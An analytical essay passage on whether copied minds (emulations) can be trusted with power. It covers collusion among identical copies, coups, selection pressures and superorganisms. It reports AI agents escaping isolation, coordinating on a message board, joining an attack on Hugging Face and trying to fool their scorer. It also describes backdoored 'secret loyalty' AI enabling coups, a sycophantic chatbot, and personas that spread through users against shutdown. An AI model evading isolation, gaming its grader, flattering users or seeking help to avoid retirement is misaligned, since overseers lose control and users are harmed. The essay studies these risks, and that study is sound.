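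Being one of many copies can also make punishment less frightening. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) uses "superorganisms" to mean groups of related emulations whose members would willingly die for the group's aims. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its lost members on new hardware, so it might see the loss as little worse than the deletions it goes through every day.

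Whether Irene's copies would feel this way depends on Irene. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned toward thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He points out that people may feel differently about a duplicate that lives alongside them instead of replacing them.

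A copy running at 100 times human speed still gets tired, and needs sleep after 16 subjective hours, which is under ten minutes of real time. But its operators can save it when it is most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over. It might also improve conduct, since tired people lose their tempers and cut corners.

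People have sometimes outlived dictators they could not remove, but they could not count on outliving a copy, because software doesn't age. The operators could give each copy a fixed life of, say, 40 subjective years, which would last 146 calendar days at 100 times human speed. Speed would make this restraint stronger, as long as the operators could still enforce it.

Cohen and Hutter point out that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity. But everyone who might have wanted it lived under all six of these restraints.

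### One abuse a day

Say that Irene abuses her one tempting decision each working day with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Over a career of 10,000 working days, or 40 years, the chance that she does so at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

Nine out of ten people like her would retire without ever having done it. For her copies, the expected number of abuses is:

1,000 copies × 100 days × 1/100,000 = 1 per calendar day

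The copies get through as many tempting decisions as Irene's whole career in 2.4 hours.

Only part of this is due to copying. A government that employed 100,000 people as honest as Irene would also see about one abuse a day, and it would get the same work done. Large governments tolerate more misconduct than that. But they also employ investigators, who work at the same speed as everybody else, and a government that hires more officials can hire more investigators. Investigators take years to train, so their numbers cannot keep up if the copies' output grows overnight.

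The harm from one abuse a day depends on what the copies can do. If Irene's copies occasionally give a contract to a friend, the city can cancel it. But suppose one abuse in 10,000 puts the copies in a position where nobody can overrule them. The expected wait is then 10,000 days, or about 27 years, which is uncomfortably short for something nobody can undo.

The calculation also assumes a fixed probability of abuse, but speed could raise or lower it. A fast copy has more time to think. If the mayor needs an answer in an hour, a copy has 100 subjective hours, enough to ask for advice and sleep on the decision several times. But a copy that works faster than its auditors can check makes more of its decisions unobserved, like the copy of the manager, and people seem to behave worse when no one is watching.

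### One character, a thousand times

The estimate of one abuse a day treats 1 in 100,000 as a known fact about Irene. In practice, the city would know at most how often people like her abuse their power, and that average could hide big differences. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 people with a record like hers would never abuse these decisions, and the remaining one would abuse 1 in 1,000. The average is still:

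0.01 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

If the city copies 1,000 different people, about ten of them will be the kind who commit abuses. Each of those ten makes 100 tempting decisions a day and abuses one in every 1,000, so together they commit about one abuse a day. If the city copies one person 1,000 times, the copies all have the same character, so there is a 99% chance that they never commit an abuse and a 1% chance that they commit about 100 a day.

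| | 1,000 different people | 1,000 copies of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Expected abuses per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody is the bad kind | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Number of bad officials, if there are any | about 10 | 1,000 |

Filling a thousand jobs with copies of one person is safer than hiring a thousand different people when a single abuse would be a disaster. If 1% of people might release smallpox from a laboratory that stores it, there is a 99% chance that none of the copies ever would, while a staff of a thousand different people would almost certainly include about ten who might. Copies are more dangerous when the harm requires many people, because if the original is corrupt, all thousand copies are too, and together they could take over a city government that ten corrupt officials could not.

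Mistakes that come to light would also quickly show which kind of person Irene is. If her copies were going to commit 100 abuses a day, the city would probably know by the first evening, and it could shut them all down at once. But a first day with no known abuses is evidence only about the temptations that came up that day and the abuses that somebody can detect. If Irene would be tempted only by something much bigger, such as control of the police, every copy will look honest until the city puts the copies in charge of the police, and then they will all be tempted at the same time.

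### Why copies make poor checks on one another

Cities and countries normally divide authority so that abusing it takes several people, instead of relying on the character of one official. This is called separation of powers. To steal from Irene's department, for example, someone might need the cooperation of the person who requests the money, the person who approves it, the person who pays it out, the auditor and the judge who hears complaints.

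If each of the five would collude with probability 0.1, and they decide independently, the probability that all of them collude is:

0.1^5 = 1 in 100,000

This multiplication works because each official's corruption is independent of the others'. If all five are copies of Irene, learning that one is corrupt may be enough to conclude that they all are. How much you learn about the others depends on what the 0.1 means.

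| Why the chance of collusion is 10% | Five different people | Five copies of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone would collude one time in ten | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One person in five would collude half the time | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 160 |
| One person in ten would always collude | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

In the top row, collusion depends on something that varies from moment to moment, like mood, so five copies can still disagree. In the bottom row, collusion depends entirely on character, so five posts protect the city no better than one. Real people are probably somewhere in between. The risk in the middle row is 0.2 × 0.5^5 = 0.00625, over 600 times the risk with five different people.

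The copies also find it easier to start a conspiracy. The most dangerous moment in an ordinary conspiracy is the first approach, because the colleague you ask may report you. A copy of Irene can work out how another copy would react by asking itself how it would react. Shulman argues more generally that copies made from the same saved state share the same motives and can therefore cooperate without laws to enforce their agreements. According to *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post about his paper, part of his argument is that cooperation brings huge gains and shared values make it easier.

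The same problem applies to honest mistakes. If Irene never learned to read a lease, she may approve a bad one, and the copy that audits it will probably pass it too.

Copies may not stay this close. When one copy gives up an evening to help another, it remembers the lost evening but not the benefit, which went to the other copy. After enough of these evenings, it may become less willing to make sacrifices, though it would probably still trust the other copies more than it trusts strangers. Copies that each want power for themselves may also have more reason to report one another than to conspire, as in the example of the hundred copies of Victor.

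#### Copies of different people

The simplest remedy is to fill the five posts with copies of different people. Even if collusion depends entirely on character, the risk is 0.1^n, where n is the number of different originals. Replacing one of Irene's five copies with a copy of someone else cuts the risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and using five different originals brings it back to 1 in 100,000. A city could require this, much as competition law stops one company from buying up all its rivals.

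This works as well as the formula suggests only if the originals are independent. If the same manager chose all five because they were agreeable, they may all give in to the same pressure. A city trying to save money might also want to fill all five posts with copies of whoever does the work most cheaply, and copies of a few people could then spread through the whole government.

#### Different information

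Two copies of Irene who know different things may decide differently. The copy that requests the money may have convinced itself that the mayor's brother is the only builder who can do the job. The auditing copy has heard none of this and sees only an inflated invoice. If Irene would report such an invoice as an auditor, the auditing copy will too.

The city can protect this difference by keeping the copies apart and giving each only the papers it needs. But the auditing copy still knows that Irene handled the invoice, and it may assume that she had a good reason for what she did. The separation also lasts only until the copies find a way to talk to each other.

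#### Rival interests

James Madison, defending the proposed US Constitution in 1788, argued that ambition must counteract ambition, meaning that officials guard their powers because they want them. The city can do something similar by giving the auditing copy a reward it cares about for each fraud it finds. This may not work on copies of Irene, who has turned down two promotions and may not want the reward. It would work better on copies of Victor, who would enjoy exposing a colleague.

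Shulman describes a stronger version for two countries that don't trust each other. Each runs its government with copies of a different person, and teams with members from both sides inspect each country for treaty breaches. Every team member can raise the alarm independently. The inspectors can send only short messages that everyone can read, and operators regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they can't take home military secrets.

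This kind of inspection is more practical with copies than with people, because no country can erase a human inspector's memory. But it depends on the two sides staying rivals, and Shulman expects that groups of this kind could merge into a single world authority. The inspectors would then all work for the same side, though Shulman sees such a merger as partly a benefit because it could prevent ruinous competition among emulations.

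### Ruling without other people

Even a dictator can't collect all the taxes or hold all the guns himself, so he has to keep the people who do these things reasonably content. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because officers in elite units would not storm the Russian parliament building.

Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has a 30% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.7^20, or about 1 in 1,250. If all 20 are copies of one officer, and refusal depends entirely on character, the chance is 70%. If the leader of the coup chose which officer to copy, it may be close to 100%.

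Tom Davidson, whose comparison of human and AI takeovers came up earlier, argued in a 2025 paper with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that AI could let a very small group seize a country. Explaining the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, he distinguished three ways to do it:

- A military coup takes over the existing armed forces, for instance through a hidden way into their computer systems.
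- A group can build up its own forces and economic strength until it can overpower the government.
- An elected leader can remove the checks on his power one by one, as Davidson thinks Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela after 40 years of fairly healthy democracy.

All three have happened without AI, but they needed a lot of willing people. Davidson thinks AI could remove that need, starting inside the companies that develop it. Hundreds of people now work on each leading model, and some of them would probably notice if someone tried to build it to serve one person. If AI systems did all the research, the head of the company could order this without needing any other person's cooperation. The company could also run hundreds of millions of copies of its best system. Davidson estimates that using 1% of the company's computing power to plan how to take power would then be equivalent to having a million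 clever, hard-working people do it.

Davidson is even more worried about secret loyalties, meaning AI systems that seem to respect the law but secretly serve one person. A government that later put these systems in its offices and its army would unknowingly give that person control of both. He also thinks industrialization helped democracy because an educated, free population made a country richer and stronger. If AI systems did the work, a government would lose that reason to treat its citizens well.

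#### Would faithful copies obey?

A faithful imitation of a person need not obey its owner, though the interview assumes that AI systems do. If an officer would refuse to storm a parliament, a faithful copy of that officer would refuse too. A government staffed with copies of stubborn, law-abiding people might therefore be harder to seize than one staffed with obedient machines.

Whoever runs the copies can get around this, though. A leader who can choose the original will choose someone who obeys. Even a principled officer is at a disadvantage if the leader can reset the copies. Suppose the officer would agree to the order one time in 500, when the leader puts it in just the right way and catches him in the right mood. A leader who asks the man himself gets perhaps one or two chances before he resigns or calls a newspaper. A leader who restores the copy after each refusal can ask 1,000 times,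 and the chance of at least one yes is:

1 − (499/500)^1,000 ≈ 86%

Once one copy agrees to do what a ruler wants, he can run as many copies of it as he likes. Copies therefore restrain him only if someone else decides whom to copy and when to reset them.

Shulman writes that copies of one saved state could staff an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", with a fresh copy replacing each one after a short period of work so that their opinions never change. There might be enough copies to assign one to every resident. He points out that they could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or a liberal democratic constitution just as well as a permanent tyranny.

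#### Objections

Davidson notes that most of the more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the 20th century happened outside mature democracies. That is somewhat reassuring for democracies, but he argues that AI will create new weaknesses in their armed forces. His argument is plausible, since an army can't be loyal to its constitution unless the people or machines in it are, but it is a prediction that goes against the record so far.

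Another objection is that no one person would have all the copies. Inventions usually spread through the economy, so a government or company using copies this way would face others with their own. Davidson thinks the leading AI company could pull far ahead, perhaps for a year, once its systems do the research. Something similar could happen with copies if the first to have them used them to make better ones. Much of the disagreement about coups is about how long such a lead would last, and any estimate of that is a guess.

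A would-be dictator also has reasons to hesitate. He would have to trust the AI systems to take power and then hand it to him, and he couldn't easily use people to control them while they did it, so his coup could end with the AI systems in charge. Copies of people pose the same danger in a more familiar form. A ruler who replaces his generals with copies of Victor depends on Victor instead. He gets closest to ruling alone by filling every post with copies of himself, but they may disagree with him about which of them is the ruler.

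### When 700 AI agents joined one attack

In July 2026, a large number of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, acted together in a way nobody had approved. The AI company OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them got in touch on a shared message board. About 700 of those went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and counted over 70,000 messages and files on the board.

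The agents were not faithful imitations of anyone, so we can't infer from this case what copies of Irene would do. But the case does show that it is hard to guarantee that instances stay apart, and giving copies different information works as a protection only if they do. Some agents also risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to learn something useful to the group, which resembles the self-sacrifice Shulman expects from superorganisms.

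Several details limit what we can conclude. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 were at most a few percent of the total, though they were more than half of those that made contact. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, they were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored them. Such a trick would have helped every one of them without leaving less for the others, so they had a reason to cooperate even if they had nothing else in common. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of their analysis, and their data missed a small part of the activity.

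The agents ran on more than one OpenAI model, but they still worked together when they had the same goal. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity to be malicious. If the city fills its five posts with copies of different people, it needs at least one who would also refuse and who has a way to tell someone outside.

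## Which personalities multiply when minds can be copied

A city that fills five posts with copies of five different people is protected only as long as that mix lasts. Suppose it also employs 500 copies of Irene and 500 of Victor, and every month it adds copies of whoever cleared more paperwork. If Victor is slightly quicker, his copies will hold nearly every post within a few years, and Irene's, though still unambitious, will be a tiny minority.

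Selection among copies happens when copies of some people come to outnumber copies of others. It can put ambitious people in charge of a city without anybody changing. Value drift is a change over time in what one mind cares about. If Irene's copies grew ambitious after 200 subjective years in office, that would be drift. The two can also work together. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson expects a copy in a family of a million to try hard to be different from the others, including in its values. Selection could then favor some copies of a person over others.

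### How fast one type takes over

The odds of one type against another are the number of copies of the first divided by the number of copies of the second. In each round of copying, the odds grow by the same factor:

odds after t rounds = starting odds × r^t

Here r is the relative growth rate, the factor by which the first type multiplies in a round divided by the factor for the second. If Victor's copies grow by 21% a month and Irene's by 10%, r is 1.21 / 1.10 = 1.1. It is also 1.1 if Victor's numbers stay the same and Irene's fall by about 9%, so one type can take over even when the total isn't growing.

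Suppose a type starts at 1% of the population, which is odds of 1 to 99, and multiplies 10% faster than everyone else. It reaches half the population when the odds are 1, so 1.1^t has to equal 99:

t = log 99 / log 1.1 ≈ 48 rounds

After another 48 rounds it makes up 99%. The table shows how many rounds it takes to reach half from two starting points.

| Advantage per round | Starting at 1% | Starting at one in a million |
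|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 1,388 |
| 10% | 48 | 145 |
| 50% | 11 | 34 |

A type that starts out 10,000 times rarer takes only about three times as long to become common, so keeping a dangerous type rare at the start helps much less than reducing its advantage.

The formula assumes that the advantage stays the same, but it may not. A city with 900 Victors might start to value somebody who can do what Victor can't. To convert rounds into time, we also need to know how long a round takes. If the city reviews its staff once a month, 48 rounds is four years.

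### Hanson's contract lawyer

Hanson begins with a contract lawyer who is already a brain emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. If she doesn't mind whether another of her exists, she will agree as long as she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If the wages are well above that, she will agree even if the copy has to borrow the money for its own computer. The same reasoning applies to each later offer, so the number of lawyers rises and their pay falls.

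Wages would fall even if most lawyers refused to be copied on these terms. A few who accept are enough, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up. Pay then falls to about the lowest wage that any of them will work for, and copies of the person who accepts that wage make up a large share of all contract lawyers.

In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson broke down where the wage ends up:

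wage = cost of hardware + cost of training / number of trained copies + premium

The premium is the amount needed to get a second good candidate to compete for the job. Suppose the hardware costs $2 an hour, training a lawyer costs $100,000, and each copy works 5,000 hours. Training then adds $20 an hour to the cost of her work if there is only one copy, but only a fifth of a cent an hour if there are 10,000.

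Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) works this out for a whole economy of emulations, which he calls ems. He estimates that once 1,000 people have had their brains scanned and there are about 1,000 useful ways to adjust an emulated mind, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware. He calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. In 1994 he had thought that if scanning a brain were very expensive compared with copying it, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might do almost all the work.

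#### Who those few people would be

In 1994, Hanson expected copying to favor capable people with extreme values, who are glad to be alive even when life is hard or short. Investors would speed this up by seeking out and lending to such people, who would be the most likely to repay. People who copy themselves recklessly because they like the idea would do well at first but end up with less wealth, and then with fewer copies. Over many rounds, selection favors whatever earns a family of copies the best long-term return.

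Selecting for people willing to work for very little isn't obviously dangerous, because it may favor those with little reason to rebel. The dissatisfied copy of Victor was dangerous partly because its honest option was worth so little to it, whereas a person who loves life on $2 an hour values that option highly.

Hanson's later list of favored traits is mixed. He expects ems to be smarter, more conscientious and more agreeable than people are now, and to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. Most would be 50 or older in subjective years, and he thinks older minds lie less and commit fewer crimes. But he expects them to act like people who get and keep power today, flattering their bosses, criticizing them less and asking directly for what they want.

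These predictions are less certain than the wage argument. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a critique on Econlib (2016), notes that the book often reasons that because people typically do something in a given situation, ems, being copies of people, will do it too. Selection weakens this reasoning, because the few people with the most copies would not be typical. Hanson could be right about the traits of the average successful professional and wrong about those of the 1,000 people whose copies fill the economy.

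Wages may also take a long time to fall. In Hanson's own growth model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first make workers more productive and raise their pay, and wages fall only once machines have taken over most jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* similarly argues that if AI systems can do any human job, technical progress could hold wages up for a while, but scarce land and energy would probably push them down in the end. Governments could also restrict copying, though Hanson thinks this would need strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance.

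### Groups whose members accept deletion

In a 2010 paper, Shulman starts from Hanson's market and argues that the groups that would win in it are superorganisms, whose members accept deletion after each short task. A copy that feared for itself would try to escape.

Such a group can also improve itself by giving thousands of copies different kinds of education, testing them, using the best as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest to free their computers. If this produced an exceptionally good lawyer who copied herself for her own benefit, she would soon drive her wage down to the cost of hardware, and nobody would recover the cost of the experiments. Members of a loyal group would limit their own copying, so the group could keep its prices up without relying on patents or courts.

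A small earnings advantage is enough for one group of copies to displace others when wages are close to the cost of hardware. Suppose a computer rents for $10 a day and a self-interested copy earns $10 a day on it. A group whose members each earn $13 a day on the same computer can offer $11 in rent. The self-interested copy can't pay that from its earnings, and it has no savings to cover the difference.

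Shulman thinks some people today already have suitable views. Some would regard being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. A soldier who would die for her country might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. Even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make them loyal to one another. If she is about to split into two copies and cares about both equally, she will do best if each cares about the other as much as about itself.

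#### Countries that refuse

A country could ban all this, but Shulman expects the ban to put it at a disadvantage. Suppose that its economy doubles every four weeks while that of a rival that allows superorganisms doubles every three. If the two economies start out equal, the rival's is 2^(52/3 − 52/4) ≈ 20 times as large after a year. Other countries might drop their bans to avoid falling behind, or the rival might force them to.

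In Shulman's case of the two powers with weapons of mass destruction, a superorganism that strikes first loses 90% of its own members but goes from half of the combined population to all of it in a single round. If its numbers double every three weeks, it can replace its losses in about ten weeks (log 10 / log 2 ≈ 3.3 doublings). A population of self-interested copies would never accept such a war, so the threat alone might make them give in.

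But the members of the superorganism in Shulman's example must be willing both to die and to kill everyone on the other side. Many people who would give their lives for their country would refuse the killing, and so would faithful copies of them. The superorganism is dangerous because somebody chose, or competition favored, people with both traits.

#### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that people with shared values find it easier to cooperate, but he doubts that sharing values takes little effort. In nature and in business, small groups such as teams and firms keep their members' values closely aligned, while nations and species do so much less. The parts of a large system change their values as they adapt to different local conditions, and finding and correcting the resulting differences could take a lot of resources.

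Starting every copy from a single version would solve this problem, but the group would lose what its members learn. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Suppose one version of Irene scores 80 at both drafting contracts and settling complaints, while two others have each spent years on one of those tasks and score 100 at it. A group that uses only the all-rounder would score 20 points lower on both tasks, and there may be no way to merge the two specialists into one mind with both skills.

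Hanson also thinks that contracts and property rights could provide most of the same gains. Farmers have long known that they might starve if their land produced too little, yet few rebelled. An emulation can even agree to its terms before it is created, for example that it will start with a certain sum and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. This would favor people who accept such deals peacefully, but Hanson thinks that would take much less selection than producing people devoted to a group. He concludes that organizations would become at most somewhat larger than they are now.

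Hanson and Shulman largely agree about deletion. *The Age of Em* predicts that short-lived copies will do most of the work, and that ems will think of ending one as choosing not to remember part of their lives. They disagree about what the copies would be loyal to. A copy that keeps its contract may accept deletion at the end of its shift but refuse to help its clan seize a city, whereas a member of a superorganism would help.

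Hanson's reply has more evidence behind it, since every large group we know of has had trouble keeping its members' values aligned. But none of those groups could make exact copies of its most loyal member or start each copy afresh from a saved state, as Shulman proposes. Contracts also need someone to enforce them. If the court's officers and the people it evicts are copies from the same clan, the court may not be able to carry out its rulings.

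### Competition that removes what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what might happen if such competition went on for a long time. He challenges the belief that evolution tends to lead somewhere good. He claims only that nothing we know rules out his two scenarios, not that either will happen.

In Bostrom's "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, emulations learn to split minds into parts and rent them out. An emulation stops doing its own arithmetic because it can rent a better arithmetic module, and later it rents modules that handle its language and make its decisions. Emulations that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out. What remains might be a rich and technically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious, which Bostrom describes as, in a sense, uninhabited.

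In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, minds remain conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. Love, jokes, sport and friendship helped our ancestors survive and have children, but in the future the most successful minds might do nothing but dull work, trying to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

The Outsourcers take minds apart, so they are no longer copies of anybody, but a world of All-Work-And-No-Fun could consist entirely of faithful copies of the few people who want to work all the time. Hanson is less worried about both scenarios. He thinks brains are too complicated for emulations to lose major human abilities, though they might lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenting. He also thinks most emulations would consider their lives good.

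#### Losing while growing

Bostrom distinguishes two ways of losing such a competition. In one, people who enjoy life run out of resources and die out. In the other, they survive and perhaps prosper, but become a shrinking share of the total. If the people who enjoy life start as 99% of the population and grow by 1% a round, while the workaholics grow by 10%, the workaholics are half the population after 54 rounds, although the others have grown by about 70%. Bostrom would still consider this a disaster because the workaholics had used up resources that could have gone into better lives.

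Bostrom thinks a society could not keep the workaholics out at the start, because some people alive today would copy themselves many times and gladly give up leisure to do it. Even a type that starts out very rare takes over fairly quickly, as the table of rounds showed. He prefers changing r, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that keep their full range of interests. But a country that did this alone would fall behind others that didn't. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. This could be a democratic world government or a stable alliance, but he warns that it could also be a permanent tyranny.

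The world authority that Shulman's superorganisms might form by merging would also be a singleton. Anna Salamon describes a less planned route in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on her joint work with Shulman. A single clan could take over by winning in the market or hacking into other people's computers. So the main remedy for dangerous selection would give somebody unchecked power, and whether that is an improvement depends on who they are.

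### Who does the choosing

The traits that selection favors depend on who decides how many copies of each person to make. Employers, a government or Victor himself might decide how many copies of Victor there are. The table shows which traits each of them would probably make more common.

| Trait | Employers choose | A state chooses | The copies choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | More | More | More, if their earnings pay for new copies |
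| Loyalty | To the employer | To the ruler or to the law | To their own clan |
| Ambition | Depends on the job | Less, especially in the army | More, if it includes wanting more copies |
| Indifference to one's own deletion | More | More | More |
| Honesty | More where they can check | Depends on the state | More toward each other |

Productivity and indifference to deletion become more common no matter who chooses which minds to copy, but neither trait makes a person trustworthy or untrustworthy. Productivity makes both good and bad people more effective. People who don't mind being deleted have one less reason to seek power, since they don't want it to stop others from switching them off, but the threat of deletion won't deter them.

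What counts as loyalty depends heavily on who chooses the minds to copy. A democracy and somebody planning a coup could both reasonably say they want copies of loyal officers, but the democracy would mean officers who refuse illegal orders and the plotter would mean officers who obey them.

Ambition is hardest to control when the copies decide for themselves whether to be copied. Suppose each copy is offered one duplication per round, and Victor's copies always accept while Irene's accept half the time. Victor's numbers double each round and Irene's grow by half, so r is 2 / 1.5 ≈ 1.33. If they start with equal numbers, Victor's copies make up about 95% of the total after ten rounds. But wanting more copies is different from wanting power. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, are pacifists, and Hanson notes that they averaged nine children per family for a century.

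Hanson is fairly relaxed about ambitious copies. He compares an uprising by emulations to one by short people against tall people. Short people could do it if they worked together, but some of their best friends are tall, and blond people might be next. He therefore wants emulations to live among ordinary people, and warns against treating them as property. The comparison is weaker if a few clans of copies do most of the work, because each clan could coordinate far more easily than short people can. Hanson expects favoritism within clans to be a bigger problem than favoritism within families is now.

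Thieves might also choose which minds get copied. Someone who steals a single copy of a person could make millions more and force them to work, so a thief would look for people who are valuable and easy to coerce. Hanson thought the risk of such theft might make emulations paranoid about security.

#### Honesty and the chance of getting caught

For honesty, the direction can flip on a single number. Say that cheating lets a clan grow 10% faster each round, and that employers catch and dismiss a share c of the cheats. The relative growth rate of the cheats is:

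r = 1.1 × (1 − c)

If employers catch 5% of cheats, r is 1.045, and cheats who start at 1% of the workforce make up half of it after about 104 rounds. If employers catch 20%, r is 0.88, and the cheats fall from 1% to 0.1% of the workforce in 18 rounds. Their share stays constant if employers catch about 9%.

Clans have a strong reason to be honest that individuals lack. Suppose each of 1,000 copies of a dishonest person has a 0.1% chance of getting caught in a round, and that employers dismiss all of them when they catch one. The chance that the whole clan loses its work is:

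1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

A single official with the same habits would have a 0.1% chance of losing his job. Similarly, Hanson suggested in 1994 that lenders could refuse any copy whose family had deliberately defaulted. Large clans in a competitive market might therefore be more honest in everyday business than people are now. But if one clan does most of the jobs, dismissing it would leave employers without most of their workers.

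A clan can also be honest where somebody checks and cheat where nobody does. It keeps its reputation and whatever it gains by cheating, so it grows at least as fast as an honest clan. Selection would then favor careful cheats over careless ones without anyone noticing.

#### What selection cannot reach

Trustworthiness also includes how a copy would act in situations that haven't come up yet. Employers reward a copy for how it handles contracts and complaints. As long as no copy has had unchecked control of a city, what each would do with that control doesn't affect how many times it is copied. Selection can change how copies would use such control only indirectly, by favoring some other trait correlated with it.

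Such a link could work in either direction. Kim and Guinote found correlations of about 0.2 between dominance and dishonesty. If employers mostly copied people two standard deviations above average in dominance, we would expect the copies to be about 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 standard deviations more dishonest than average. If employers mostly copied agreeable and conscientious people, as Hanson expects, the copies might well be more honest than average. Nobody has measured how any of these traits correlates with willingness to give up great power. With only 1,000 originals or a few dozen, chance would matter too, because one person could be copied a billion times for reasons unrelated to character.

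### A chatbot that its users fought to keep

Nobody has copied a person, so there is no record of selection among copies of people. The closest cases involve chatbot personalities. A company decides how many instances of each model to run, and its users can influence that decision.

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o. Many protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought the old model back for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep GPT-4o, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*.

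Huiqian Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% said the writer's work depended on it. Many objected to losing the choice. The posts were all in English and came from only 381 accounts on one platform, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) also found that users had reasons besides attachment, such as whether the replacement was good enough.

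The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. OpenAI (2026) retired it on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The campaigners replied that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users couldn't choose the old model. QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese history of the campaign, reports that a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures by October. The campaigners' demands had shrunk from bringing it back to a promise not to delete it. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o will also be removed from OpenAI's service for software developers in January 2027.

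OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer more warmth and let users adjust it. In this case, selection favored a trait, which the company copied into new models while shutting down GPT-4o.

Users' approval can also favor a bad trait. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o praise almost anything users said, including clearly dangerous plans, and withdrew it within days. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post partly drafted with AI, claims that test users had come back more often to the flattering version and that OpenAI released it despite a warning from its safety team. The post is weak evidence of what happened inside the company, but any company that chooses between versions by how often people come back will tend to keep the flattering ones unless someone overrides that measure. Families began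 suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven lawsuits filed that November accused GPT-4o of manipulating users emotionally.

#### Personalities that spread through their users

Some chatbot personalities have spread without any company deciding to run more of them. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) documents personas that emerged in long conversations, nearly always with some form of ChatGPT. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other chats, and moved personas to other companies' models, often at the chatbot's suggestion. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, users started a project with the persona in about 30% of cases.

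These are collected anecdotes, and nobody knows how many conversations produced no such persona. Lopez writes that many cases seem fairly harmless. A commenter on her post suggested that the users may have thought they were helping conscious beings in danger, in which case "misguided charity" is a better description than "parasitism". The personas didn't need aims of their own to spread, because if some kinds of text make people want to pass them on, those kinds will become more common.

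#### How far the parallel holds

GPT-4o wasn't a faithful imitation of anyone, and OpenAI was always able to shut it down. The protest affected the timing and the design of later models, but it didn't save GPT-4o. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its retired model Claude Opus 3 available to paying users in 2026, which QbitAI presents as the company's own policy. So far, companies have mainly chosen which models to keep, and users have had a weaker influence on those choices.

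The case does show that people's affection can protect a mind from deletion whether or not it deserves protection. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to respond to feelings can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that regulators may have limited time to control a system's behavior before too many people are attached to it. If a city found a fault in Victor after ten years, everyone whose complaint he had settled kindly could oppose his removal.

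A copy of Victor would also be better able than GPT-4o to use this affection. No one has shown that GPT-4o organized any of its own defense, but Victor has sought councillors' support for years, and his copies would know which citizens to call.

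## How a person's values change over long subjective time

A city could avoid selection among copies by keeping a single copy of Irene in charge of its contracts and never replacing it, but that copy could still change. At 1,000 times human speed, it would have lived 1,000 subjective years by its first annual review, more than eight times the longest human life on record, Jeanne Calment's 122 years.

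If an imitation of a person, Irene, changes its values in its 600th subjective year, the change isn't necessarily a copying error. But nobody can check this against Irene, because she won't live that long.

### What counts as value drift

A copy's behavior can change without its values having drifted. Suppose Irene gives small contracts to local builders because she wants people in the city to have work. Eighty subjective years later, her copy gives every contract to one large firm from outside the city.

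The copy may simply have learned some facts. If it learned that the local builders bring in all their workers from outside while the large firm trains apprentices from the city, it still wants what Irene wants and knows more about how to get it.

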